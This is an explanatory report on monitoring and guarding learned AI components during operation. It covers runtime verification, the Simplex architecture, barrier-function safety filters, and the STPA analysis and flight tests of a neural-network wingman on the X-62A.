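# Operation-time assurance of deployed AI: monitors, data checks and safety guards

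## What operation-time assurance is and how it works

Operation-time assurance means checking an AI system while it is in use and limiting what it may do when a check fails. It complements design-time assurance, the evidence that engineers gather before release by testing, analysis or proof. A car that brakes for pedestrians, an aircraft that steers by camera and a software agent that sends e-mail for its owner will all meet situations that their tests did not include. Engineers therefore add components that monitor the running system and can override it. The methods come largely from safety engineering, control theory and a branch of computer science called runtime verification, and most of them are older than the AI systems they are now used on.

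A learned component, such as a neural network, is a part of a system whose behaviour comes from training on data. A monitor observes the system and reports whether some condition holds. A safety guard is a monitor that can also block, alter or replace the AI's action. The fallback is the simpler behaviour that takes over when a guard intervenes, such as braking to a stop or returning control to an older controller.

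### Why evidence from before release falls short

In conventional software for aircraft or trains, engineers write the requirements down, programmers turn them into instructions, and an assessor can trace any piece of code back to the requirement behind it. Learned components lack this traceability. In the white paper *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), engineers from Airbus, Renault, the French railways and other organisations attribute the problem to the fact that data, rather than written instructions, determine what a learned component does. Training adjusts a large set of numerical weights until the outputs match the examples. No weight corresponds to a requirement such as "detect people in wheelchairs", so an assessor cannot trace the weights back to the requirements.

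Often nobody can write the requirement down. Delseny and colleagues give the example of "pedestrian". A dictionary defines it as "a person going on foot", which leaves out wheelchair users. Replacing "pedestrian" with "person" fixes that, but "person" then needs a definition, and the dictionary defines it as "human". Following the chain of definitions never leads to one that a program could apply to an image, so in practice the training images define the term. Their white paper concludes that the dataset has to count as part of the specification. Gaps and accidents in the data therefore become gaps and accidents in what the system is supposed to do.

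The usual measures of how thorough testing is also don't work for neural networks. For critical software, engineers measure how much of the code their tests run. The equivalent for a neural network is the share of neurons activated, but Rueß and Burton (2022) point out in *Safe AI* that a single test case satisfies this measure, which makes it too easy to be useful. A stricter criterion from aviation, which looks at combinations of conditions, is impractical because it can require a number of checks that grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

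An error rate from a test set does not carry over to the road either. Delseny and colleagues work through a classical result from learning theory, by Vapnik and Chervonenkis, that limits how far the error in operation can exceed the error in training. The main term of the limit grows with √(VC/N), where VC measures the complexity of the model and N is the number of training examples. For a model with a complexity of 100,000 and a permitted gap of one in 100,000, N comes to about 10<sup>15</sup>. Tighter limits exist for some cases, but collecting that many labelled images is impractical. Even a reliable error rate must be converted into failures per hour before a safety engineer can use it, and the result depends on where the system operates. A detector that misses one obstacle in a thousand fails 0.06 times per hour in a city, where it meets an obstacle every minute, and 0.001 times per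 hour in the countryside, where it meets one every hour.

Mathematical proof can provide some assurance. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) cite tools that prove properties of networks as large as those common in control and perception. But each proof holds only for a stated set of inputs and a stated model of the surroundings, and a deployed system may meet conditions outside them. The researchers call what the proofs leave uncovered a "residual assurance gap" and propose to close it during operation.

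### From a possible loss to a reaction

Safety engineers decide what a guard must protect against by working backwards from harm. They first list losses, such as injury to people, damage to the vehicle or failure of the mission. Eclipse, an open-source software foundation, reproduces these examples from a standard handbook on hazard analysis, along with advice to leave individual components and specific causes out of the list. The engineers then identify the hazards that could lead to those losses. In slides on System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a widely used method of hazard analysis, Thomas (2013) defined a hazard as a system state that will lead to an accident when combined with a particular set of worst-case conditions in the environment.

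Suppose a learned driving function controls a car that is following a lorry. The loss is an injury in a collision, and the hazard is that the car is too close to the lorry. This harms nobody as long as the lorry keeps moving, but if the lorry brakes hard, the car hits it. The definition places the hazard in the system and the other conditions in the environment because the designers can control the gap but not the lorry's brakes.

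The safety goal is therefore that the car must keep a safe distance. A sensor cannot measure "safe" directly, so the goal needs a measurable condition, such as a radar distance of at least 10 m. The monitor checks every reading against that limit. If the condition fails, or is about to fail, the guard cuts the throttle and a conventional braking controller takes over as the fallback.

Every step in this chain can go wrong. The radar may misread the gap, 10 m may be enough on a dry road but too little on ice, and an analyst may have missed a hazard. In *The Safety of Autonomy*, McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues (2024) think that hazards in complex surroundings can realistically be identified only scenario by scenario. Their procedure starts with the operating context, works through hazardous scenarios within it and then derives safety requirements. In their example, physically identical humanoid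 robots would present different hazards in a retirement home and in a factory. They also want designers to plan for the system leaving its intended conditions, because handing control back to a person may not be practical at that moment. The results go into a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use.

Rueß and Burton express the aim of the chain as EB(S) ⊆ S, where S is the set of situations that the engineers know to be safe, called the safety envelope, and EB is an automatic emergency brake. The formula requires that if the car is inside the envelope when the brake begins to act, it also ends up inside the envelope. The difficulty is in defining S. In 2022 Rueß and Burton conceded that engineers still knew very little about how to construct such envelopes systematically.

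Some reactions take longer than a few seconds. For software services, *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a review of research and industry practice, lists repairing the data, restoring an earlier version of the model, retraining it and restricting what the system offers. The review also explains why ordinary IT monitoring is not enough. A server can answer every request on time and without an error message while the predictions get steadily worse, because a learned system's behaviour also depends on incoming data, its operating environment and feedback from its own use.

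### Checking a run against a stated property

Runtime verification checks the actual run of a system against a precisely stated property. *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL* (Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, 2007) distinguishes it from model checking and testing. Model checking examines all possible runs of a mathematical model of the system, and the number of states to examine often becomes unmanageable. Testing tries selected inputs. Runtime verification examines only the current run or a recorded one. It suits neural networks well because it needs no model of the system and works on a black box. However, it establishes nothing about runs that have not happened. In the strict sense, it also only detects violations, and the guard handles the response.

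The properties are usually written in a temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". Signal temporal logic applies these operators to measured quantities. *MSTLO* (Thomsen, Madsen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a requirement that, whenever the temperature exceeds 100 degrees during the next 100 minutes, it must return below 90 degrees within 5 minutes. Rueß and Burton say a similar pattern is common in autonomous systems: the system must perform some action within a given number of seconds of some event.

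For the car, the property is "always (distance ≥ 10 m)". At each reading, a monitor can compute a margin, technically called robustness, by subtracting 10 m from the distance. The margin for the whole "always" property is the smallest so far, because a single violation breaks the property. For "eventually", the monitor would take the largest margin, since the condition only has to hold once. According to *RTAMT* (2025), a paper on a monitoring tool of that name, Fainekos and Pappas were the first to add such margins to temporal logic.

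| Reading | Distance | Margin now | Smallest margin so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 m | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 12 m | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 11 m | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 9 m | −1 | −1 |

The readings satisfy the property if the margin is positive and violate it if the margin is negative. *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026) treats a margin of exactly zero as inconclusive.

The third column shows the advantage over a yes-or-no check. A yes-or-no monitor gives the same answer for the first three readings and changes it only at the fourth, when the car is already too close. But the margin shrinks throughout, falling by 3 m between the first and third readings, or 1.5 m per reading, so a simple extrapolation puts it below zero at the fourth. A guard set to intervene whenever the margin drops below 2 m would have acted at the third reading, before any violation. *Quantitative Monitoring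 of Signal First-Order Logic* (2026) proposes, as future work, feeding the margin back to the controller so that it steers away from violations. This would require a monitor that is fast compared with the control cycle.

After the third reading, the car has so far kept to "always at least 10 m", but the journey continues. Bauer and colleagues argue that a monitor limited to "true" and "false" would mislead here, and they add a third verdict, "inconclusive". The verdict is false if no continuation of the run could satisfy the property, true if every continuation would, and inconclusive otherwise. Their example is the rule that nothing bad may happen until a program has called its initialisation function. The verdict is inconclusive until one of the two occurs, then becomes permanently false if something bad came first or permanently true if the call did.

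For many safety properties, a monitor can reach only one of the two verdicts. "Always at least 10 m", with no time limit, can be found false at any moment but never true, because the next reading might violate it. For some properties, such as "Every request eventually receives an answer", a monitor can never reach either verdict, because a pending request might still be answered and a later one might not be. Engineers avoid this problem by adding deadlines.

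With a time limit in place, Thomsen and colleagues' tool can also quantify the "not yet known" state by computing an interval that contains every value the final margin could still take. If the car's radar cannot return a distance below zero, the interval after the third reading runs from −10 to 1, because the worst future reading would give a margin of −10 and no future reading can raise the margin above the 1 already recorded. The interval includes positive and negative values, so the verdict is open. After the fourth reading, the interval runs from −10 to −1, so the property is definitely violated.

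These computations can be very fast. For a property of the form "whenever this happens, that must follow within a deadline", the tool took about 0.3 microseconds per reading on a laptop to give a plain verdict. Computing the interval took about 470 microseconds for the same property and 2.7 milliseconds for a harder one. In a simulation of an incubator whose lid was opened partway through the run, the monitor detected that the temperature failed to recover in time.

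### What a monitor can watch

The monitor described so far checks a distance, which is a fact about the car and its surroundings, but it could also check the learned component itself. The survey *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception* (2021) groups the methods by whether they examine the component's inputs, internal activations or outputs.

An input check compares sensor data with the model's training data. If a camera image is out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the training data, the system can flag the network's answer as unreliable before the network produces it. But the network can also be wrong on familiar inputs. Rueß and Burton note that a monitor measuring the distance to the nearest training example reports zero uncertainty on the training examples themselves, including those the network gets wrong.

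Checks on internal state monitor which neurons respond. One method records the activation patterns that occur during training and raises an alarm when a new pattern appears in operation. Delseny and colleagues regarded this and the detection of unfamiliar inputs as open research topics, with no guarantee of reliability. Output checks test whether the answer is plausible, sometimes using physical laws. For example, if a pedestrian appears to move 15 m between two video frames, the output is wrong, and recognizing the error requires no knowledge of neural networks. It is much harder for these checks to catch a pedestrian who is missing from the output.

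Monitoring the state of the whole system, such as distance, speed or altitude, is most closely connected to the hazard, and it works whichever component failed, or even if none did. But it warns late, because the car has to be drifting towards the lorry before the distance shows a problem, whereas an input check could have raised the alarm when the camera image first became strange. Some important properties also can't be monitored. Zheng and colleagues mention properties that depend on hidden physical states or future behaviour, and others that take too long to compute in the time available.

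### The Simplex architecture

A monitor is of little use in a moving car unless something can take over. The standard arrangement is the Simplex architecture, and its classic statement is a 2001 article by the computer scientist Lui Sha, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation supervised by Sha, describes it as combining two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers originally wanted to try out complex new controllers on safety-critical systems and to update control software during operation. The architecture later proved suitable for deep learning components too.

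The architecture has three parts. A high-performance controller does the work, and nobody has to prove it safe. A simple controller performs less well, but engineers can verify it. A decision module monitors the system and selects which controller to use. In this report, the decision module is the guard and the simple controller is the fallback.

In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha explains the principle with sorting. Suppose engineers have proved a slow sorting program correct but can't prove a fast one correct. They can still use the fast one if they restrict it to rearranging the list, so that it can't add, delete or change items, then check that the result is in order and set a time limit. If the check fails or the time runs out, the slow program sorts the list. The output is correct whatever the fast program does, and Sha remarks that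 even a human could replace the fast program.

Steering a machine is harder, because there is often no way to check that a command is the right one. Sha's solution is to check whether the command will leave the system in a state from which the simple controller can keep it stable. If the command might lead to instability, the guard rejects it. Otherwise the guard allows it, without proof that it is right. Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller is sophisticated and new, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747 that have been in service for more than 25 years. Under the normal controller, the aircraft should fly only within the range that the secondary controller can handle.

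Zheng and colleagues describe the effect as separating capability from authority. The learned controller can be as capable as its builders can make it, but it has authority over the machine only while the safety conditions hold. They distinguish two ways to withdraw that authority. Switching hands the whole task to the simple controller, while shielding leaves the learned controller in place and blocks or modifies individual actions. A guard can do both, shielding against a single bad command and switching when the assumptions behind the whole operation have failed.

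Sha states the conditions that the scheme rests on. Faults in the complex part must not be able to corrupt the simple part or the guard, and the simple part must run on time and work correctly despite all the faults that the engineers have assumed. A fallback must also exist. Delseny and colleagues observe that engineers typically turn to machine learning for tasks that no other method performs as well. Simplex can usually still be used for these tasks, because the fallback only has to be safe. For example, a braking controller that cannot drive through a city can still stop a car. Finding a safe fallback is harder for an aircraft, which cannot stop in mid-air. How much to trust the guard is a separate, large problem.

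### Acting in time

A correct alarm that comes too late protects nobody. For a guard to work, the time to detect the problem, the time to decide on a reaction and the time the fallback needs to take effect must together be shorter than the time left before harm occurs:

t(detection) + t(decision) + t(fallback) < t(harm)

A car travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) that can brake at 6 m/s² needs about 33 m to stop, which is the square of its speed divided by twice its deceleration (400/12). It covers another 2 m for every 0.1 s that passes before the guard acts. If a stationary obstacle appears 40 m ahead, the car has just under 7 m to spare, so detection and decision together can take no more than about a third of a second.

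Suppose the monitor takes ten readings per second and, to avoid braking for a single faulty reading, waits until three in a row look bad. This can take 0.3 s, during which the car travels 6 m, and the car then stops less than a metre from the obstacle. With a delay of 0.5 s, it hits the obstacle at about 6 m/s. Each extra reading makes a false alarm less likely but lets the car travel another 2 m before braking. Rueß and Burton stress that a human driver is no alternative here, because emergency braking requires faster reactions than people can manage.

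By the same arithmetic, the condition "at least 10 m" is adequate only at low speeds. With a delay of 0.3 s, a car approaching a stationary obstacle at 9 m/s needs about 9.5 m to stop, so 10 m is just enough. At 20 m/s it needs more than 39 m, and a guard that braked at 10 m would act far too late. The threshold has to rise more than proportionally with speed, because braking distance grows with the square of the speed. It also has to include the distance travelled during the guard's own delay, so a slower monitor requires a larger gap.

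## Keeping a neural autopilot clear of other aircraft

Like the car behind the lorry, an aircraft joining a formation has to approach another vehicle without hitting it. In this manoeuvre, which pilots call a rejoin, the wingman closes the gap to the lead aircraft and settles into a set position beside or behind it. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network*, analysed a proposed flight test in which a neural network would fly the wingman. The project, led from the US Air Force Research Laboratory, nicknamed the test "Have Leash". A guard would stop the wingman from colliding with the crewed lead aircraft or leaving the test range. Aviation engineers use the term run-time assurance (RTA) for this arrangement, in which a trusted guard and fallback bound an untrusted function. The industry standard for RTA is ASTM F3269.

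The network would learn by reinforcement learning. Over thousands to millions of simulated interactions, it tries commands, receives rewards for good results and penalties for bad ones, and adjusts its weights to increase its reward. Once trained, it receives the positions and movements of both aircraft and outputs commands for pitch, roll, speed and yaw.

Hobbs and colleagues assumed easy conditions. The two aircraft would fly by day, in clear weather, within an altitude band that ruled out hitting the ground, and with no other aircraft nearby except perhaps one taking photographs. The lead aircraft would fly pre-planned manoeuvres, and a safety pilot on board the wingman could take over at any moment. The wingman would be either a Learjet or the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses to run experimental flight-control software. Hobbs and colleagues did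 the analysis before the system existed, to find out what the designers would have to build.

### From losses to requirements

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), the hazard analysis method that supplied the definition of a hazard above, treats an accident as a failure of control, whether or not a part breaks. In one Have Leash scenario, the guard sends a speed in feet per second to a component that interprets it as knots. Both components work as designed, yet a command for 500 feet per second would become one for 500 knots, about 70% faster. An analysis limited to broken parts would miss this error. Researchers have since applied STPA to language-model agents.

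The method begins by identifying losses, and Hobbs and colleagues list five: death or injury, damage to property on the ground, damage to an aircraft, the consequences of entering prohibited airspace, and failure to achieve the mission's goals. They include mission failure partly because a failed test means another flight, with its risks to the crew.

The analysts work back from the losses to six hazards. The aircraft may come too close to another aircraft or to terrain, lose control, leave the permitted airspace, manoeuvre so hard that it injures the pilot or damages the airframe, fail to store its test data, or fail to carry out the planned operations. A table links each hazard to the losses it can cause. Leaving the airspace, for example, can lead to any of the first four losses. The hazard of manoeuvring too hard was inspired by an older system that automatically pulls fighter jets up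 before they hit the ground. Its designers required that the rescue itself not harm the pilot or the aircraft.

Each hazard is then inverted to give a safety constraint, which this report calls a safety goal. For example, "Aircraft violates minimum separation" becomes "Aircraft shall satisfy minimum separation requirements".

Some rules did not fit this scheme because breaking them briefly does little harm. A wingman that crosses the lead's jet wash quickly may be fine, but one that lingers there may wear out its airframe or lose control. Hobbs and colleagues therefore added four "soft" constraints. For instance, within 500 feet of the lead, the wingman's nose should stay at least 50 feet behind the lead's tail, and between 100 and 300 feet, the wingman should close at less than 10 feet per second. The designers would penalise the network for breaking these rules during training, and the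 safety pilot would watch for violations, but the guard does not enforce them.

The next item is the control structure, a diagram of which component commands which and what feedback it receives. At the top level, the ground station, the lead, the wingman and other aircraft exchange nine signals, and another 17 run inside the wingman. On the most important path, the network sends its desired command to the guard, which passes a safe command to a control selector. The selector forwards either that command or the safety pilot's to the airframe, which sends position reports back to all the others.

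The analysts then take the signals one at a time and ask how each could be unsafe. STPA recognises four kinds of unsafe control action:

- a component gives a command in a situation where it is dangerous;
- a component fails to give a command that the situation requires;
- a command comes too early or too late;
- a continuous command lasts too long or stops too soon.

For every unsafe action, they look for causal scenarios, which explain how the action could happen. They then write at least one requirement for each scenario that would prevent it or limit its effects.

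### Tracing one hazard to the guard

Take the hazard that the wingman comes too close to the lead. It can lead to death or injury, damage on the ground, or the loss of an aircraft, and the matching constraint is that the wingman must keep the minimum separation. Of the signals in the control structure, the one from the guard to the control selector bears on this most directly, since it carries the command that should keep the aircraft apart. Hobbs and colleagues found that it could fail in several ways, including these three:

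| Unsafe action | Possible cause | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| The guard sends a command that breaks the minimum separation | A position report is wrong | The guard must check its inputs against their history and the aircraft's limits, and alert the safety pilot if one is unreasonable |
| The guard sends no command when separation depends on one | No safe command exists | The guard should alert the pilot that it has failed |
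| The guard sends its command too late | The calculation overruns its time slot | The guard must finish within a portion of the time slot |

The tables contain no example of a guard command that lasts too long or stops too soon. They show that kind of unsafe action only in radio messages, such as when the lead pilot's warning omits details the wingman's crew need.

The paper gives no totals, but its appendix contains 69 distinct unsafe control actions and 86 numbered requirements. Of the requirements, 16 concern the guard's output and 42 concern the information that the lead sends to the wingman. There are 42 partly because the analysts wrote nearly the same requirement for each item of the lead's data, including position, orientation, airspeed, acceleration and fuel. The tables cover only eight of the 26 signals. Hobbs and colleagues describe them as work in progress, so the totals come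 from an unfinished analysis, and a finished one would be longer.

The exercise changed the design by showing the need for six more signals, including one that alerts the pilot to faults in the network and one that lets the crew switch off or adjust the guard. It also exposed a problem with redrawing the geofence, the virtual boundary of the test area. The crew may need to do this in flight as conditions on the range change, and the new boundary could leave the aircraft too close to the edge to turn in time. The analysts therefore required a check on the new values before they reach the guard, and recorded the assumption that the safety pilot, not the network, is flying when the boundary changes.

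The requirements are less useful as a test standard. Under one, the guard must cope with "a reasonable amount of noise or dropouts" in its data, and many others refer to a contingency plan that nobody had yet written. Hobbs and colleagues leave it to later design work to set the acceptable rates of missed dangers and false alarms, and the speed at which the guard must run. STPA can show that a late command is dangerous, but finding the longest safe delay takes a separate calculation.

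### Filtering, switching and latching

Hobbs and colleagues distinguish filtering, switching and latched guards. A filtering guard is a shield that makes only small changes to the command. A switching guard flies a pre-planned safety manoeuvre and returns control once the danger has passed, while a latched guard keeps control until a stated criterion is met.

The ground-collision system for fighter jets is a switching guard. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system predicts the aircraft's path over the terrain and, if that path leads to a crash, rolls the wings level and pulls up. The manoeuvre is easy to analyse because it is always the same. It also interrupts whatever the aircraft was doing, but this matters little when the aircraft would otherwise hit the ground.

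A rejoin is different because the wingman is supposed to get close to the other aircraft. A switching guard could break off the approach repeatedly. If it handed control back as soon as the gap opened, the network would close the gap and trigger the guard again. Latching prevents this rapid alternation but leaves the network without control for longer. A filter can let the approach continue at a safe speed. One of the main goals of Have Leash was to be the first test of a filtering guard on a full-scale aircraft.

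### The filter as an optimisation

The filter's task is to find the command closest to the one the network wants, among all those that keep the aircraft safe. In mathematical form:

u<sub>act</sub> = argmin<sub>u</sub> ‖u<sub>des</sub> − u‖², subject to BC<sub>i</sub>(x, u) ≥ 0 for every i

Here u<sub>des</sub> is the network's desired command, x is the aircraft's state, and u<sub>act</sub> is the command that the filter sends on. "Argmin" means the value of u that minimizes the expression after it. Each BC<sub>i</sub> is a barrier constraint for one of the limits that the aircraft must stay within. If the desired command satisfies all of them, the smallest possible difference is zero and the filter sends the command on unchanged.

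Writing the barrier constraints is the difficult part. A fixed minimum distance fails here, as it did for the car. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a wingman that is exactly at the minimum and closing too fast to stop. The limit must account for what the aircraft can still do, so that every state counted as safe has a command that keeps the aircraft safe. Control theorists call a set of states with this property control invariant.

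In one dimension, with the wingman flying straight at a lead that holds its speed, the safe set consists of the states in which the following margin is zero or more:

h = d − d<sub>min</sub> − v²/(2a)

Here d is the distance between the aircraft, d<sub>min</sub> is the minimum separation, v is the closing speed, and a is the greatest deceleration available. The last term is the braking distance from the previous section. The margin h is therefore the distance beyond the minimum that would remain if the wingman braked as hard as it could from now on.

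The barrier constraint limits how fast this margin may shrink. It requires that

ḣ + αh ≥ 0

where ḣ is the rate of change of h and α is a positive constant that the designer chooses. (Hobbs and colleagues allow a more general function in place of αh, as long as it increases steadily and equals zero when h does.) When h is zero, the constraint forbids any further decrease, so the wingman cannot leave the safe set. This is a condition that the mathematician Mitio Nagumo published in 1942. When h is large, the constraint permits it to fall quickly.

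To turn this into a limit on the command, let u be the commanded deceleration. The distance changes at the rate −v and the closing speed at the rate −u, so

ḣ = −v + (v/a)u

Substituting this into the constraint and solving for u gives, for any positive closing speed,

u ≥ a(1 − αh/v)

Suppose the wingman is closing at 40 m/s, can decelerate at 5 m/s² and must stay 150 m from the lead, and suppose α is 0.1 per second. These are illustrative numbers, not values from the paper. The braking distance is 40²/10 = 160 m, so h is zero at 310 m. At 400 m the margin is 90 m, and the constraint lets it shrink by a tenth of that per second, or 9 m/s. Without braking, it would shrink at 40 m/s. Each 1 m/s² of braking reduces that rate by 8 m/s, so the wingman must brake at (40 − 9)/8, or about 3.9 m/s². The same calculation at other distances, always with a closing speed of 40 m/s, gives:

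| Distance | Margin h | Permitted shrinkage | Minimum braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 710 m | 400 m | 40 m/s | 0 |
| 600 m | 290 m | 29 m/s | 1.4 m/s² |
| 500 m | 190 m | 19 m/s | 2.6 m/s² |
| 400 m | 90 m | 9 m/s | 3.9 m/s² |
| 310 m | 0 | 0 | 5 m/s² |

With only one command and one constraint, the optimisation is trivial. At 400 m, the filter raises a network command of 1 m/s² of braking to 3.9 m/s², but leaves a command of 4.5 m/s² unchanged because that is already more braking than necessary. Beyond 710 m, the filter allows the wingman to speed up a little.

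If a badly trained network never brakes, the filter brakes instead. The margin can then shrink by at most 10% of its current value per second, so a 400 m margin is still at least 147 m after ten seconds and 54 m after twenty. In the ideal model, the margin never falls below zero.

The choice of α determines how early the filter acts. With α at 0.5 per second, it would require no braking until the wingman was 390 m away, then increase to full braking over the next 80 m. This gives the network more freedom but makes the intervention more abrupt and leaves less time to detect an error. Either way, full braking is required at 310 m, because that distance depends only on physics.

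A real aircraft moves in three dimensions and must respect several limits at once, so the filter solves a quadratic program, a standard optimisation problem that computers can handle quickly, with one constraint for separation and others for the geofence. These constraints can conflict. If the lead flies along the edge of the range, the turn that avoids the lead may take the wingman over the boundary. Designers have to show that a command satisfying all the constraints always exists. In case they missed something, the guard must also alert the pilot when it finds no safe command.

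### The layers around the network

Have Leash would not have relied on the filter alone. Hobbs and colleagues count three guards around the network, including the safety pilot, each with its own responsibilities.

The filter enforces both separation from other aircraft and the geofence. If the network stops sending commands, the filter works from the last one it received. If it has received none, it works from a command to continue the present manoeuvre.

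The test aircraft also has its own envelope protection monitor, which does not depend on the experiment. It tracks quantities such as the angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air), airspeed, roll and the load on the airframe. Its limits are tighter than the aircraft's own, which leaves the pilot room to recover. If the aircraft exceeds one, the monitor disconnects both the network and the filter, the aircraft goes back to handling like an ordinary F-16 or Learjet, and the safety pilot takes over. The monitor is a switching guard, and triggering it also ends the test. It does not measure the distance to the lead aircraft, so a wingman could fly smoothly into a collision without triggering it.

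The safety pilot backs up both of them and is the only guard for the soft constraints. The filter doesn't account for jet wash, for example, so the pilot has to avoid it. The control selector switches to the pilot's commands if the filter's signal disappears, and Hobbs and colleagues suggest two to four redundant connections between the pilot's controls and the selector. They also acknowledge that the pilot may be distracted, lose sight of the lead or pass out in a tight turn. One requirement is that pilots end the test if they lose sight of the lead for too long.

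These layers can interfere with each other. If the filter avoided the lead aircraft with a turn steeper than the envelope monitor allows, the monitor would disconnect the filter mid-manoeuvre. Under the requirements, the filter must therefore avoid the lead aircraft while staying within the monitor's limits. How much margin to leave between the filter's manoeuvres and those limits was still an open question in 2022, since too little would cause needless disconnections.

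Hobbs and colleagues planned to introduce the risks gradually. The first tests would check the filter's separation function, then the geofence, then both together. Some would use a scripted controller in place of the network, because a script can fly the same dangerous approach every time, which makes the guard's response easier to measure. At first, the lead could be a computer simulation or a person in a ground simulator, so the wingman would have no real lead aircraft to hit if the guard failed. Tests of the network would come afterwards, with one version trained without the guard and another with it.

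### What has flown

Other AI pilots flew the X-62A while Have Leash was still being planned. Lockheed Martin's *VISTA X-62 Advancing Autonomy, Changing the Face of Air Power* (2023) reports that an AI agent had flown the aircraft for more than 17 hours by February 2023, and calls this the first time that AI had engaged on a tactical aircraft. The Air Current, an aviation news outlet, reports that the late-2022 flights took place under tightly constrained conditions. Many of the flights were part of Air Combat Evolution, a programme of the US military's research agency DARPA that uses dogfighting as a test problem for AI. The Air Force Research Laboratory reported that engineers could swap algorithms on board within minutes.

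*USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024), the official account of the programme, reports that the team changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software across 21 test flights. When software changes that quickly, evidence gathered before release soon goes out of date, but a guard that stays the same can keep protecting the aircraft while everything it supervises changes. In September 2023, the X-62A flew against a crewed F-16 (DefenseScoop, 2024). The two aircraft practised defensive manoeuvres, then offensive ones, and finally nose-to-nose passes in which they came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, fast enough to cover that distance in just over a second.

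Kohler clearly documents one safeguard, the safety pilots on board, who could disengage the AI independently but never had to during the dogfights. The gradual build-up was another precaution, and the X-62A tests any experimental controller within a restricted envelope with automatic disconnection. Kohler mentions no filter that corrected the AI's commands and doesn't report how often the envelope limits were triggered. The flights are good evidence that a learned controller can fly a fighter under close supervision, but not that a barrier-function filter works.

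That evidence comes from other work, because Have Leash does not appear to have flown, at least under that name. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) presents a filter for the two functions that Have Leash needed, but Singletary and colleagues note that all such work on fixed-wing aircraft had remained in theory and simulation. They then put a related guard, called Guardrails, on the X-62A. In 14 test scenarios over five flights, it enforced limits on g-force, altitude and position, alone and in combination. A human pilot tried to break the limits, and the guard kept the aircraft within them every time. To the team's knowledge, this was the first use of a barrier-function method on a full-scale fixed-wing aircraft.

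Unlike the filter in the Have Leash analysis, Guardrails simulates at each moment what would happen if a backup manoeuvre, such as a return to level flight, began immediately. It records the smallest margin along the simulated path and checks that the path ends in a state known to be safe. This is close to Sha's test for the Simplex architecture, which is whether the simple controller could still keep the system safe. For the wingman in the worked example, with full braking as the backup manoeuvre, the smallest margin along the path is d − d<sub>min</sub> − v²/(2a), the same h as before. Simulation also works for aircraft whose motion is too complicated for a formula.

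Guardrails then mixes the pilot's command with the backup command, in proportions set by a number λ between 0 and 1. The pilot has full control when λ is 0, and the backup manoeuvre takes over completely as λ rises to 1 near a limit. The team gave up searching for the safe command closest to the pilot's because, with this kind of margin, the search would require calculating how the whole simulated path responds to small changes in the starting state, which takes too much computation for a detailed aircraft model. Mixing takes less computation but may change the pilot's command more than safety requires.

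The Guardrails flights differed from Have Leash in two ways that limit what they can prove about Have Leash. First, Guardrails is designed to supervise AI as well as people, but in flight it supervised a person, and a neural network might get into situations that a test pilot would not think to try. Second, the limits concerned only the aircraft's own state. Keeping clear of another aircraft requires knowing where that aircraft is, which is harder for the sensors.

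In *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection*, Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues (2024) tested a neural network with a barrier-function filter on small quadrotors, which flew in a caged indoor space to imitate a spacecraft inspecting another one. The filter enforced six constraints. The one against collisions uses the same braking-distance reasoning as the example above and limits the spacecraft's approach speed to √(2 × maximum deceleration × remaining distance). A separate guard, based on the physics of quadrotors instead of spacecraft, kept the drones from hitting each other or the walls. Dunlap and colleagues report that the network and the filter coped with real disturbances. However, the drones' positions came from a motion-capture system in the room, which aircraft in the sky don't have.

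AI-enabled systems now routinely fly mock dogfights within visual range, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge*. In February 2026, Lockheed Martin announced that the X-62A had flown with an AI agent trained to evade missiles (The Aviationist, 2026). Military Aerospace's *Edwards AFB upgrades X-62 VISTA into open autonomy testbed* reports that in another campaign, the aircraft used live infrared data to intercept a T-38 jet autonomously 27 times over eight flights. By July, an AI agent was also flying an F-16 converted from the ordinary fleet, with a human supervising (DARPA, 2026).

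One of these campaigns, HAVE HOLIDAYS, comes close to Have Leash. Kohler reports in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* that in April 2026 the programme put an outside developer's AI agent on the X-62A and tested "enhanced safety rules" that stop autonomous vehicles from breaking limits set by the user. Kohler does not explain how the rules work or how they performed. There is still no public result for the full combination, in which a filter keeps a neural network clear of a real aircraft.

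### Errors in the model and the sensors

The filter's guarantee holds only if the aircraft brakes as the model predicts and is where the sensors report it to be. In the worked example, if the wingman can decelerate at only 4 m/s², it needs 200 m to stop instead of 160. Full braking that starts 310 m from the lead then brings it to 110 m away, 40 m inside the limit, even though the filter worked as designed.

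Sensor errors can also reduce the real separation. If the position reports overstate the distance by 30 m, a reported separation of 150 m will really be 120 m. If the true closing speed is 45 m/s instead of the measured 40 m/s, full braking that starts at 310 m will end with the aircraft about 108 m apart. At a closing speed of 40 m/s, a report that arrives one second late overstates the distance by up to 40 m. The lead's own movements matter too. If it slows down at 2 m/s² while the wingman brakes, the wingman's effective braking falls to 3 m/s², and the aircraft close by 267 m before their speeds match. The Have Leash plan deals with unexpected braking by having the lead fly pre-planned manoeuvres, which would not help in combat.

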